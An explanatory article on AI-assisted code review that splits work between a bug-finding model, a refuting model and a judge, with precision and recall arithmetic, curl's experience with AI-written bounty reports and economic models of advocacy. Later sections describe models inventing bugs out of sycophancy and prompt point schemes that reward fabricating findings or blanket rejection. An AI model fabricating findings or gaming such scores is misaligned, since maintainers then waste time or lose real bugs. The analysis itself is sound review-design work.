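# Finder and Refuter: Splitting AI-Assisted Review Between Opposed Roles

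## Two kinds of reviewing error and the split between finder and refuter

AI-assisted review uses AI systems to look for errors in a piece of work, most often a change to a computer program, but sometimes a mathematical proof or a scientific paper. A reviewer, human or machine, can miss an error that is there or report one that is not. Some review systems use separate roles to guard against these two mistakes. A *finder* lists every possible error it can, with little concern for whether each one is real. A *refuter* then tries to show that each entry is wrong, and a *judge* decides which entries to keep.

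The finder and the refuter are usually language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. It relies only on what it learned in training and on its *context*, which is all the text available to it at that moment, including the instructions, the material under review and the conversation so far. The same model can give different opinions on a claim depending on whether its context contains the whole earlier discussion or only the claim (a *fresh context*). An *agent* is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can open files, run code, read the output and choose its next step.

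### Counting the errors

Suppose a developer proposes a change to a website that lets users upload profile pictures. Programmers call this proposal a *pull request*, a set of edits that colleagues review before it joins the main code. Suppose also that the change has exactly five bugs, and that the organizers of the exercise know all five because they planted them.

A *finding* is any error that a reviewer reports, real or not, and a *false alarm* is a finding that is not real. *Recall* is the share of the five bugs that the reviewer reports. *Precision* is the share of the reviewer's findings that are real. A cautious reviewer might report two findings, both real, for a precision of 100% and a recall of 40%. An eager one might report twelve, of which four are real, for a precision of 33% and a recall of 80%. The usual way to combine the two measures is *F1*, their harmonic mean (twice their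 product divided by their sum), which is low if either one is low.

Now a refuter goes through the eager reviewer's twelve findings. It rejects seven of the eight false alarms, and it also rejects one of the four real bugs. That last mistake is a *false rejection*. (The term also covers a correct piece of work, such as a sound proof, that a checker marks as flawed.)

| Reviewer | Findings | Real | Recall | Precision | F1 |
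|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 2 | 40% | 100% | 0.57 |
| Eager | 12 | 4 | 80% | 33% | 0.47 |
| Eager, then a refuter | 4 | 3 | 60% | 75% | 0.67 |

These invented numbers make the refuter look good because they assume it rejects false findings at a higher rate than real ones. If it had rejected both at the same rate, precision would have stayed at 33% and recall would have dropped. The example also assumes that someone knows the full list of bugs. Nobody does in real code, so people can measure precision by checking each finding, but they can only guess at recall or measure it against a partial list.

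### Why one reviewer has to choose

After reading a change, a reviewer has some strong suspicions and some faint ones, and must decide how strong a suspicion has to be to be worth reporting. Unless every real bug arouses more suspicion than every imaginary one, lowering that threshold means reporting more of both. An instruction to find everything and report nothing false doesn't specify a threshold, so the model will choose one itself. A more capable reviewer can miss fewer bugs and also report fewer false ones, but at any given level of skill the tradeoff remains.

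Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench*, tested two reviewing agents on 174 pull requests from established open-source projects, each with a bug that the project later fixed. One agent read each change in a single pass. The other went back over its own review, under instructions to look for missed bugs and refine its comments. A separate model then classified every comment as a hit on the known bug, another valid suggestion, or noise. With OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the second pass raised recall from 27.0% to 32.8% but lowered the ratio of useful comments to noise from 5.11 to 1.95. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, recall rose from 18.4% to 27.6% and the ratio fell from 2.89 to 0.91, so more than half of its comments were noise. For GPT-5.2, the percentages work out to ten more bugs caught (57 against 47) and roughly 160 more noise comments.

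The ratio of useful comments to noise is a better guide to false alarms here than precision, which seems to point the other way because it rose slightly for GPT-5.2, from 3.6% to 5.1%. The benchmark records only one bug per pull request, so a correct remark about anything else counts against precision, and the second pass produced far fewer such remarks. Both models date from 2025, so the levels are probably out of date, but the direction of the trade matters more.

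Splitting the job lets a system decide twice whether to report a suspected defect, the second time with more evidence, though the trade-off between missed defects and false alarms remains. The finder can report faint suspicions because a false alarm now takes up some computing time instead of an engineer's afternoon. The refuter has a narrower task, since it only has to look for a fact that would disprove one claim rather than search the whole change. Each role can also have its own instructions and, where developers train models specially for it, its own reward.

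### One finding, from report to verdict

In the profile-picture change, for example, the finder reports that a picture with a width of zero will crash the site because the resizing function divides by the width. The refuter receives this claim and the code. It traces where pictures come from and answers that the upload page rejects any picture less than one pixel wide before resizing begins, citing the line that does so. This is a good refutation if every picture passes through the upload page.

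The judge has to settle whether the refutation holds. Suppose it searches for other uses of the resizing function and finds an import tool that administrators use to load old pictures in bulk, and that skips the upload page. The refutation fails and the finding stands. A judge that accepted the refuter's confident answer and line number without searching would have thrown out a real bug. The judge in such systems may be another model, a vote among several, a fixed rule or a person. An execution check, which settles a finding by running code, can replace much of the argument. Here somebody could test the finding by importing a picture of zero width.

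*Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a more elaborate version, developed during a 31-day search for defects in security libraries, compilers and the C++ language standard. Several finders search different parts of the target and must say why each candidate might not be exploitable. In the first round, one agent argues that the candidate is real and two argue that it is not. The two opponents see only the claim, not the advocate's reasoning, so that the advocate's framing cannot influence them. A candidate advances only if the advocate gives a plausible account of how an attack would work and neither opponent produces a refutation grounded in the code. The second round has two advocates and three opponents. The remaining candidates then go through a practical test and a critique by a model from a different developer, and a person reviews what is left.

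The pipeline discarded about 135 of the roughly 171 candidates in the security part of the campaign. We can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether the refuter was discerning or merely harsh. Agarwal also wrote the final version of the protocol only after most of the work was done, and assigned many of the rejections to its stages in retrospect.

### Courtrooms and code review

A refuter filters the finder's claims. It tries to disprove each finding but is not asked to look for other bugs, so it cannot raise recall above what the finder achieved. This limits the comparison with a trial in which the finder prosecutes the code and the refuter defends it, because a defence lawyer can also build a rival case, call witnesses and point to another suspect. Some designers take the comparison literally. Agarwal describes VulTrial, another system for detecting vulnerabilities, as a mock court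 with a prosecutor and a defence. The roles can also be reversed. Agarwal gives the refuters "a pure prosecution role", because in that scheme the finding is the accused.

The finder resembles a colleague who comments on a change in ordinary code review, and the refuter resembles the author who replies that the situation in question can never arise. The tone of the exchange is about the same, but the author knows what the code is for and has to fix the bug after losing the argument. The refuter knows the code's purpose only if someone supplies it, and it doesn't have to fix the bug. In designs like Agarwal's, it may deliberately be given less information than the finder had.

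### Who did the refuting before

Much of the demand for automated refuters comes from people who were doing the job by hand. curl is a free program and software library for transferring data over the internet. From April 2019 the project ran a *bug bounty* on the HackerOne platform, which paid outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities (bugs that an attacker can exploit). In *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (September 2025), curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described a security team of seven people who received three or four reports a week. Most reports identified no security problem, but assessing one could take from hours to several days and usually involved several team members.

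By then the reports had become much worse. More than 15% of submissions used to be real vulnerabilities, but from the start of 2025 fewer than 5% were (Stenberg, 2026, *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). In his weekly email of December 20, 2025, Stenberg counted twelve submissions on HackerOne in the previous week, none of them confirmed. The bounty ended on January 31, 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg blamed "AI slop", meaning worthless machine-written reports, but he also thought that human reporters were doing worse and that the money attracted people who would argue endlessly for a bad finding. Reports went to GitHub for a month, then back to HackerOne from March 1, still without rewards (Stenberg, 2026, *curl security moves again*).

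curl may have been an unusually bad case. HackerOne's figures for the preceding year showed the volume of reports flat or slightly down at comparable projects, among them Ruby, Rails and Node.js. Yet Node.js had its own complaint: in Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), the project wrote that low-quality reports had passed the level it could handle over the winter holidays, and it began to demand a track record from anyone submitting one.

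AI tools were also finding real bugs in curl during the same period. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, credited AI scans with two to three hundred bug fixes over eight to ten months, including probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities. The trouble was that strangers could pass on whatever a model produced, and with no automatic tests to screen security reports, seven maintainers had to do all the refuting. Stenberg noticed that proposed code changes didn't cause this trouble, because some 200 automatic jobs test each one before a person spends any time on it.

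The pause of the Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that had paid rewards for curl and other open-source projects, is a less straightforward example. Agarwal attributes it to a volume of AI-assisted submissions that nobody could sort through. HackerOne (2026), which runs the fund, gave a different reason when it stopped taking new submissions on March 27. It said that AI-assisted research was discovering vulnerabilities faster than open-source projects could fix them, and that the fund existed to support both discovery and repair. Its notice does not mention false reports. Node.js then lost its own bounty because it had no other money for it, as its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding* explains. A refuter can help with a backlog of true findings only by clearing false ones out of the way.

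That backlog has since become curl's main problem. On April 22, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer an issue. The confirmed share of reports was back at 15 to 16%, at about twice the 2025 volume. In what he called an unscientific poll, maintainers of the Linux kernel, Firefox, Python and more than twenty other projects told him they saw the same trend. In his weekly email of May 18, 2026, he mentioned 18 reports within 24 hours, as many as had once arrived in two months. To recover, the team refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In autumn posts in *Tag Archives*, Stenberg wrote that slop had been practically gone since the spring but that the maintainers were still close to their limit. Slop has not declined everywhere. Markovic (2026) reported on October 5, in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, that Google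 had stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed its reviewers.

The false alarms that remain at curl are subtler. On November 5 a scanning service run by the AI company Anthropic sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' initial verdicts: five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one proposed a patch that would have introduced the flaw it warned about. Precision was therefore 11% counting only vulnerabilities and 91% counting everything that needed fixing. The project had also recently raised its bar for minor vulnerabilities, which lowered the 11% figure further. A refuter that checks only whether the described behaviour is real would have passed 41 of the 45. To spare the maintainers most of the sorting,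 it would also have had to dispute whether each bug was a vulnerability, much as Agarwal's refuters disputed severity scores and argued them down in eight of nine measured cases.

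## What a refuting stage does to precision and recall

Two rates determine how much a refuter helps: the share of real findings it rejects, *a*, and the share of false findings it rejects, *b*. Suppose the finder has reported R real findings and F false ones. After the refuter has gone through the list, (1 − *a*)R real findings and (1 − *b*)F false ones remain on average. Two formulas follow:

- recall after = recall before × (1 − *a*)
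- odds after = odds before × (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)

The odds are the number of real findings for each false one. A precision of 0.20 means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Precision equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

Recall can only fall, and precision rises only if *b* is larger than *a*. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves the second formula, a form of Bayes' rule, for any step that accepts or rejects candidate answers. The proof assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent of the producer's, given whether the candidate is right or wrong. Without that assumption, the formula holds only if *a* and *b* are measured on this particular finder's output. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found that strong models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if it came from themselves or their own model family. A value of *b* measured on another family's findings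 may therefore be too high for a refuter that shares the finder's family.

### Ten defects, then one

In a program with ten real defects, a finder might report eight of them along with 32 false alarms, for a recall of 0.80 and a precision of 0.20. If the refuter rejects 15% of the real findings and 90% of the false ones, 6.8 real and 3.2 false findings remain, and precision and recall are both 0.68. The refuter multiplies the odds that a finding is real by 0.85/0.10, or 8.5, raising them from 1 to 4 to slightly better than 2 to 1. F1 rises from 0.32 to 0.68.

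A starting precision of 0.20 is fair. In the code review tests in *OpenCodeReview* (2026), the two configurations of Anthropic's Claude Code with the highest recall had a precision of only 0.07 to 0.08. The same refuter would raise that to about 0.40.

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) measure the benefit by the number of items a person must examine for each real finding kept. If *p* is the share of initial findings that are real, that number is 1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)/(*p*(1 − *a*)), which is one divided by the final precision. In the example, it falls from 5 to about 1.5.

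If the program has one real defect instead of ten and nothing else changes, the finder still catches a real defect 80% of the time and still raises 32 false alarms. Refutation reduces the real findings from 0.8 to 0.68 on average, and the false ones from 32 to 3.2. Recall is still 0.68, but precision falls to about 0.18, so a person has to read almost six findings for each real one. To bring precision back to 0.68, the refuter would have to reject 99% of false findings instead of 90%.

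So a two-stage system's precision on a benchmark full of planted bugs is a poor guide to its precision on ordinary code, where bugs are scarcer. Precision can also shift within one project over time. As the confirmed share of curl's reports recovered between 2025 and April 2026, the precision of the refuter in the example would have risen from at most 0.31 to about 0.6 without any improvement in the refuter.

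### Refuters that add nothing

If *a* equals *b*, the multiplier is one. The refuter in the example discarded 30 of 40 findings. If it had discarded 30 at random, it would have left two real findings and eight false ones on average. Precision would have stayed at 0.20, and recall would have fallen to 0.20.

In practice, some checkers reject everything, even correct work. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that models write to check whether an agent has completed a task. For each model, 88 to 96% of the false rejections came from programs that rejected every attempt at their task. An average value of *a* can therefore hide a refuter that loses almost no correct findings on most material but loses all of them on the rest.

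Even a refuter with good rates adds little to a careful finder. If the finder reports eight of ten defects and two false alarms, the refuter raises precision from 0.80 to 0.97 but lowers recall from 0.80 to 0.68, and F1 stays at exactly 0.80. In general, F1 improves only if (*b* − *a*)F is greater than *a* times the number of real defects. This condition is easier to meet when the finder raises more false alarms.

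ABSENTIA, a system that looks for missing or wrong permission checks in web applications, includes a step in which an agent states what a piece of code must guarantee and then constructs a request that would break the guarantee. Duarte, Oke and colleagues say in *ABSENTIA* (2026) that this step cut the number of reports by a third and raised the share that a checking model confirmed from 40.5% to 50.8%. Recall changed by at most one vulnerability on a set of 30 known ones.

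Treated as a refuter, the step would have an *a* of about 0.16 and a *b* of about 0.45, for a multiplier of only 1.5. Roughly one confirmable finding in six disappeared, although the number of known vulnerabilities found barely fell. This reconstruction is rough because the step also changes how the agent searches, rather than only filtering a finished list.

### Several refuters and their votes

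With two refuters, the system needs a rule for combining their verdicts. It can drop a finding if either refuter rejects it, or only if both do. With three, it can also go by the majority. The table applies these rules to the ten-defect example, assuming every refuter has the same rates as before and their mistakes are independent.

| Refuters, and when a finding is dropped | Real left | False left | Precision | Recall | F1 |
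|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 32 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| One | 6.8 | 3.2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Two, if either rejects | 5.78 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| Two, if both reject | 7.82 | 6.08 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Three, if any rejects | 4.91 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Three, if a majority rejects | 7.51 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Three, if all reject | 7.97 | 8.67 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

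When a single rejection is enough to discard a report, each new refuter multiplies the odds that a surviving report is real by 8.5 and multiplies recall by 0.85. Precision is close to perfect after three refuters, but by then the system has lost more than a third of the real defects that the finder caught. Aksu's theorem on stacking checks shows that a modest number of them can reach any desired reliability, but it applies to systems that can generate a new answer whenever they reject one, so a false rejection only leads to another attempt. In review, a real defect that a refuter rejects is lost unless a finder reports it again.

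The majority rule gives higher precision and recall than the single refuter. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2025), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, derive the same formulas for diagnostic tests and find the same improvement when three reasonably good tests vote. The improvement depends on each refuter being right more than half the time on real findings and more than half the time on false ones. If each refuter rejected 60% of real findings, a majority of three would reject 65%.

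Running the refuters one after another gives the same verdicts as running them all at once and takes fewer readings. If either of two refuters can drop a finding, the second needs to read only the ten findings that survived the first, for a total of 50 readings instead of 80. A majority vote needs the third refuter only where the first two disagree, which lowers the expected total from 120 to about 88.

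### When refuters make the same mistakes

The table's weak point is its assumption that refuters judge independently. If two refuters always gave the same verdict, adding the second would leave both precision and recall at 0.68 under either rule.

Most pairs of refuters fall between independent (*ρ* = 0) and identical (*ρ* = 1), where *ρ* is the correlation between their verdicts on false findings. The chance that both let a false finding through is (1 − *b*)² + *ρb*(1 − *b*). The veterinary study *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs* makes an equivalent correction when it combines two tests on the same sheep.

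When *b* is 0.90, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, so a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the surviving false alarms, from 0.32 to 0.61. A correlation of 0.5 raises them to 1.76. If verdicts on real findings are also correlated at 0.5, two refuters that can each drop a finding alone reach a precision of 0.78, well short of the 0.95 in the table, and a recall of 0.63.

Correlation on real findings helps recall somewhat under this rule, because the refuters then reject the same defects instead of different ones. But adding a second refuter lowers both precision and recall if the two accept the same persuasive false alarms and reject real findings independently. They then leave 5.78 real findings and 3.2 false ones, so precision drops to 0.64 and recall to 0.58. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) similarly warn in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed*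 that requiring two positive medical tests usually raises precision, but may not if the tests are strongly correlated and the correlation differs between healthy and sick patients.

Their own data show how misleading it can be to assume that errors are independent. They looked at patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice, and counted a patient as positive if either result was positive. (The equivalent for refuters is to drop a finding only if both reject it.) The first test caught nine of ten cancers. If errors were independent, repeating it should have raised the detection rate to 99%, but the second test missed the same cancer and the rate stayed at 90%. Ten cancers are too few to support a firm conclusion. The 1,299 patients without cancer provide stronger evidence. Both tests were negative for 86.4% of them, compared with the 81.1% expected if errors were independent.

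Large panels have the same problem. By a standard formula, *k* votes with an average correlation of *ρ* are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. As the panel grows, that number rises toward a limit of 1/*ρ*. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes.

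Rare shared failures can do as much damage as a steady correlation between voters' errors. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that when each voter errs 20% of the time, a majority errs on only 1.96% of cases. If there is also a 10% chance that something about a case misleads the whole panel, so that each voter errs 80% of the time on it, the majority's error rate rises to 11.57%. Even unanimous verdicts are then wrong one time in ten. Adding voters wouldn't help, because a larger panel's majority is even more likely to be wrong on the misleading cases.

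### Choosing a setting

F1 treats precision and recall as equally important, and few projects would. A more useful calculation compares the false alarms a refuter removes with the real findings it loses. In the ten-defect example, the first refuter removes 28.8 false alarms and loses 1.2 real findings. Leaving aside its running cost, it is worth having as long as a missed defect does less harm than 24 false alarms.

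A second independent refuter that can also drop findings on its own removes another 2.88 false alarms but loses 1.02 real findings, so it is worth adding only if a miss does less harm than about 2.8 false alarms. A third would make sense only where a false alarm does three times as much harm as a miss. That could be true of minor style problems, but hardly of security holes.

If there is one real defect instead of ten, the first refuter is worth having up to a cost ratio of 240 and the second up to 28. More refuting is justified when defects are rare, because there are fewer real defects for the refuter to reject by mistake. Fanshawe and colleagues similarly conclude that the best way to combine medical tests depends on how common the disease is and how each kind of mistake affects the patient.

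A refuter can also make a second pass by the finder more worthwhile. The second pass that Pereira and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 added about 16 worthless comments for each extra bug it caught, so it was worthwhile only if missing a bug was worse than 16 false alarms. A refuter with the rates used here would lower that threshold to about two. This estimate is probably too generous, because it assumes that the refuter handles the second pass's less certain findings as well as it handled the first batch.

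The harm from missing a real finding is often hard to quantify. Nie and colleagues avoid having to do so by setting a limit on false rejections and then removing as much bad material as the limit allows. If refuters could reject at most 5% of real findings, the majority vote in the table would be ruled out because it rejects 6.1%. The limit would favour two refuters who must both agree to reject a finding, since they reject only 2.3% of real ones. With a limit of 10%, the majority vote would be the best choice.

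False alarms do more harm in checking mathematical proofs, because one confirmed error condemns the whole proof. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) describes how repeating the search for errors under that rule tends to raise recall and lower precision, since extra runs can add flagged errors but never remove any. A refuter therefore has to reject nearly all the false alarms. If a finder raises 32 false alarms against a sound proof and the refuter rejects each independently with a probability of 0.90, the proof survives only 3% of the time. For 95% of such proofs to survive, the refuter would have to reject 99.8% of false alarms.

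Nie and colleagues have the refuting model judge each proposed error 16 times. They reject a proof only if the share of votes confirming its most damaging error reaches a threshold, set to keep false rejections within a chosen limit. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a 5% limit, this caught 70.4% of the flawed proofs in a set of university competition problems. The same model voting 16 times on each proof as a whole caught 38.4%, and adding more of those votes helped little. Both methods' thresholds were set using the test problems themselves, so either method would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

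## How rewards and penalties set each role's bias

The shares of real and false findings that a refuter rejects both depend partly on how readily it rejects anything. Many designers try to adjust that readiness with incentives, giving the finder points for reporting a bug and the refuter points for disproving one. Economists studied similar arrangements long before language models existed, because courts and governments also employ people to argue one side. They asked why a decision maker would hire two partisans when one impartial person could investigate both sides.

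### One investigator or two advocates

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue that an impartial investigator is hard to motivate. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, restate the model from *Advocates* in a simple form. A decision maker can keep the status quo or move in one of two opposite directions, A and B. Evidence for only one direction justifies moving that way. With evidence for both or neither, keeping the status quo is best.

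Searching for evidence takes effort that the decision maker can't observe. It's also hard to base a contract on the evidence, because an outsider would have trouble verifying it. But anyone can see the decision, so the agents' pay has to depend on that.

Suppose searching either side costs an agent $100 in effort and succeeds 30% of the time. The decision maker hires one agent and offers a bonus if the decision is A or B. After searching one side, the agent has a 30% chance of the bonus. Searching the other side as well raises the chance only to 42%, because evidence on both sides cancels out and leaves the status quo. The bonus must be at least $833 for that gain of 12 percentage points to be worth another $100 of effort. The agent then earns $350 on average for $200 of work. If each search succeeded half the time, the second would add nothing to the agent's chances, and no bonus would be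 large enough. Offering a bonus for keeping the status quo wouldn't help, because the agent could collect it without searching.

Now the decision maker hires two advocates, one who earns a bonus only for A and one only for B. Each earns its bonus if it finds evidence and the other doesn't, which happens 21% of the time. A bonus of $476 is enough, and each advocate then earns $100 on average, which equals the cost of the work. In general, if a search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, the single agent needs a bonus of *K*/(*x*(1 − 2*x*)), while each advocate needs only *K*/(*x*(1 − *x*)). *Partisan Advocates* extends the analysis to contracts that also reward the information itself, and again finds that partisans are cheaper to hire than impartial agents.

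A reviewer that must both find bugs and check them is in a similar position to the single agent. It might notice a possible division by zero, then discover that an earlier line rules out a zero divisor, and have nothing to report despite doing both jobs well.

Beniers and colleagues then consider having the advocates take turns. If both search at once, an early discovery by one discourages the other, which can then at best restore the status quo and earns nothing for doing so. To keep both searching, the decision maker has to pay for the status quo too, and some of that money goes to agents who found nothing. If the second advocate starts only after the first has reported, its bonus can depend on the report. In the example, $333 for restoring the status quo would be enough. Beniers and colleagues compare this to national budgets, where a ministry first argues for its spending and the finance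 ministry then looks for cuts. A finder followed by a refuter works in the same order. The disadvantage is that decisions take longer or rest on less searching.

### What partisans hold back

Paying partisans to search solves only part of the problem, because they also choose what to disclose. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who investigates alone with one who hears two self-interested parties. Hearing the parties was strictly better, even when the lone arbitrator was on average as well informed as they were, because each improvement in a party's information is worth more than the one before. This is not true of the arbitrator's own information.

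That result depends on the model. *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) assumes that the parties are better informed but the investigator is neutral. Its adversarial court compares the most favourable piece of evidence from each side, while its investigator averages all the evidence. Neither method is always better.

*Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) considers an adviser who wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different belief about the facts. This disagreement makes the adviser search harder, because the adviser expects the evidence to change the decision maker's mind and knows that coming back with nothing will look like hiding something. The disagreement also leads the adviser to hide results that would move the decision maker further from the adviser's view.

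Che and Kartik conclude that a little disagreement is better than none, because even a slight difference of opinion gives the adviser a reason to persuade and causes hardly any concealment. This assumes the adviser chooses how hard to search. If that effort were fixed, a like-minded adviser would be best, because disagreement would only lead the adviser to withhold information.

### Cross-examination without a reply

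A refuter's work is often closer to cross-examination than to searching for evidence, because it tries to make the finder's claim look unreliable. In *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, Fluet and Lanzi (2026) model how cross-examination affects a court's decisions. A plaintiff has to prove a case. One piece of evidence always exists, and in their numerical example it points the right way 70% of the time. Half the time there is also a second piece, which settles the case. Either side can hide evidence but can't forge it. When the plaintiff presents only the first piece, the court must consider whether the plaintiff is hiding the second.

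Cross-examination tests that suspicion imperfectly, so some honest plaintiffs fail and some dishonest ones pass. The defendant's lawyer picks the test that the plaintiff is most likely to fail, as long as failing it would still persuade the court. The harshest such test leaves the court exactly undecided about a plaintiff who fails, and the defendant wins ties. Given the same evidence, the court then makes as many mistakes as before, but more of them hurt the plaintiff.

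Mistakes increase because both sides also search less. The plaintiff has less to gain from evidence that may fail the test, and the defendant can rely on questioning instead of finding evidence. A right of reply, which lets the plaintiff's own lawyer ask further questions, undoes most of the harm.

| Procedure | Plaintiff finds evidence | Defendant finds evidence | Honest plaintiff fails test | Dishonest plaintiff fails test | Correct decisions |
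|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cross-examination | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and reply | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

A court with direct access to all the evidence would be right 85% of the time, so allowing a reply improves only slightly on having no cross-examination. In a second version of the example, where it is easier to make a witness look dishonest than to clear one, even cross-examination with a reply is slightly worse than none (76.0%). Fluet and Lanzi show that allowing a reply leads to the same result as questioning by a neutral judge who can use the same tests.

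A refuter supplies evidence when it cites the line of code that prevents a crash, much like a defendant who finds the second piece of evidence. If it only calls a finding speculative, it is cross-examining without adding evidence, and a judge that accepts the objection may just trade false alarms for false rejections.

### Which assumptions fit language models

All these economic models except Shin's and Kobayashi and Froeb's explicitly depend on inducing someone to make an effort. The operator, rather than the language model, pays for the model's searching and can ask for more by changing the instructions or raising the budget. Language models sometimes stop too early, but the operator can deal with that directly, without setting up a contest. To the extent that the operator sets the amount of searching, Che and Kartik's analysis favors a like-minded adviser.

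The ban on forged evidence fits even less well, because a language model can report a bug that isn't there and describe a sequence of events that could never happen. A judge that can open the code can catch some of these false reports, since a claim about line 40 is easy to check by reading that line. In that respect code review is easier than a trial, where the court can't observe the events directly.

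Fluet and Lanzi's court trusts a plaintiff more if the defendant probably searched successfully and still had nothing to say in reply. A refuter's failure to object is also weaker evidence when the finder and refuter are the same model, because both may have overlooked the same line.

The advice to discount a partisan's claims still applies. So does an older result by Milgrom and Roberts, which Beniers and colleagues summarise, that opposed parties are especially useful to a naive decision maker, who learns only what somebody presents and infers nothing from silence. A language model acting as judge may well be naive in this way.

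For language models, the main reasons to use two roles are separate reporting thresholds and fresh contexts. The difficulty of motivating one investigator matters much less. Developers can make rewards affect a model by applying them in training, but a reward described only in a prompt has an effect only if the model acts on the description.

### Points for finding, refuting and judging

In March 2026 a programmer who posts as @systematicls proposed such a prompt in a widely copied article, *How To Be A World-Class Agentic Engineer*. The programmer blamed many false alarms on *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to give people what they seem to want. A model told to find a bug will report one, even if it has to invent it. The remedy was to use this tendency on both sides. One agent earns 1, 5 or 10 points for each bug it reports, depending on severity. Another earns a bug's points by disproving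 it, but loses twice as many if it dismisses a real bug. A referee then decides which bugs are real.

Other programmers turned the idea into *skills*, instruction files that a coding agent can load. *Find Bugs*, published by ozten, gives the full wording of one version. It tells the finder to try to beat a high score of 85 and tells the refuter that it loses 20 points for wrongly dismissing a critical bug. The judge gets 1 point for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one.

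Taken literally, the points imply a threshold for each role. The finder loses nothing for a false report, so it can only gain by reporting a suspicion, however faint. It also gains nine points by calling a style problem critical. The target of 85 points gives the finder a reason to invent bugs as well. The profile-picture change had five bugs, which could earn an honest finder at most 50 points, so it could reach 85 only by making up more.

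For the refuter, let *p* be the chance that a finding is real and *s* its points. Rejecting it earns *s* with probability 1 − *p* and loses 2*s* with probability *p*:

- expected points for rejecting = (1 − *p*)*s* − 2*ps* = (1 − 3*p*)*s*

Confirming earns nothing, so the refuter should reject a finding only if the chance that it is real is below 1/3. The severity *s* does not affect this threshold. A refuter following this rule would dismiss a possible security hole at the same odds as a possible typo, even though the larger penalty in the prompt seems to require more care.

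With a penalty of *m* times the points, the refuter should reject a finding only if its chance of being real is below 1/(1 + *m*). Doubling the penalty is therefore right for a project that considers a missed bug twice as bad as a false alarm. A project that would rather read 24 false alarms than miss one bug needs a penalty of 24 times the points, which lowers the threshold to 4%.

If *p* is the judge's estimate of the chance that a bug is real, its expected score is 2*p* − 1 for accepting the finding and 1 − 2*p* for rejecting it, so it should accept when *p* is above 1/2. This scoring penalizes a missed bug and a false alarm equally. In ozten's version, the judge rules on every finding, so its threshold overrides the refuter's. If both put the chance that a bug is real at 40%, the refuter does not dispute the finding, but the judge rejects it. In *adversarial review*, another version,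 the judge rules only on disputed findings, so the same finding would survive.

### When rejecting everything wins

A less obvious weakness of the refuter's score is that it favors rejecting a finding whenever the finder's usual precision is below 1/3, if the refuter knows nothing else about the finding. The table uses the earlier example of a finder that reported 32 false alarms and a refuter that rejects 15% of real findings and 90% of false ones, and it assumes that every finding is worth one point.

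| Program | Confirm everything | The refuter from the example | Reject everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten defects (8 real findings, 32 false) | 0 | 26.4 | 16.0 |
| One defect (0.8 real findings on average, 32 false) | 0 | 28.6 | 30.4 |

With ten defects, a careful refuter earns the most, but one that rejects everything still earns more than one that confirms everything. With one defect, rejecting everything earns more than careful work, although it makes the whole review useless. The double penalty can't prevent this when real bugs are rare. The finder's points make this worse, because every extra false alarm lowers precision and raises the score for rejecting everything.

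One remedy is to raise the penalty for a wrong disproof. In the one-defect program, the careful refuter outscores the blanket one if that penalty is more than about 4.7 times the points. Another remedy is to require evidence for each rejection, whatever the odds. Ozten's prompt does this too, with an instruction that "this seems fine" isn't a valid reason.

### Nobody keeps the score

Nobody actually awards the points used in this arithmetic. The instructions in *Adversarial Bug Hunt*, another version, state that the scores are a prompt technique and "are not tracked". The judge's supposed access to verified answers is also deliberate wording, meant to make it more careful. Each agent works in its own context and stops after one task, so it never receives the result.

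Sources disagree about whether the points still have an effect. danpeg, in *bug-hunt*, calls them "load-bearing" and expects the double penalty to produce "calibrated caution". *adversarial review* claims less for the penalty, saying it "won't prevent all incorrect dismissals", and expects the refuter to disprove some real bugs. *hunter skeptic referee* asks the refuter to work out the risk and expected value of each dismissal, which at least puts the calculation into the model's instructions.

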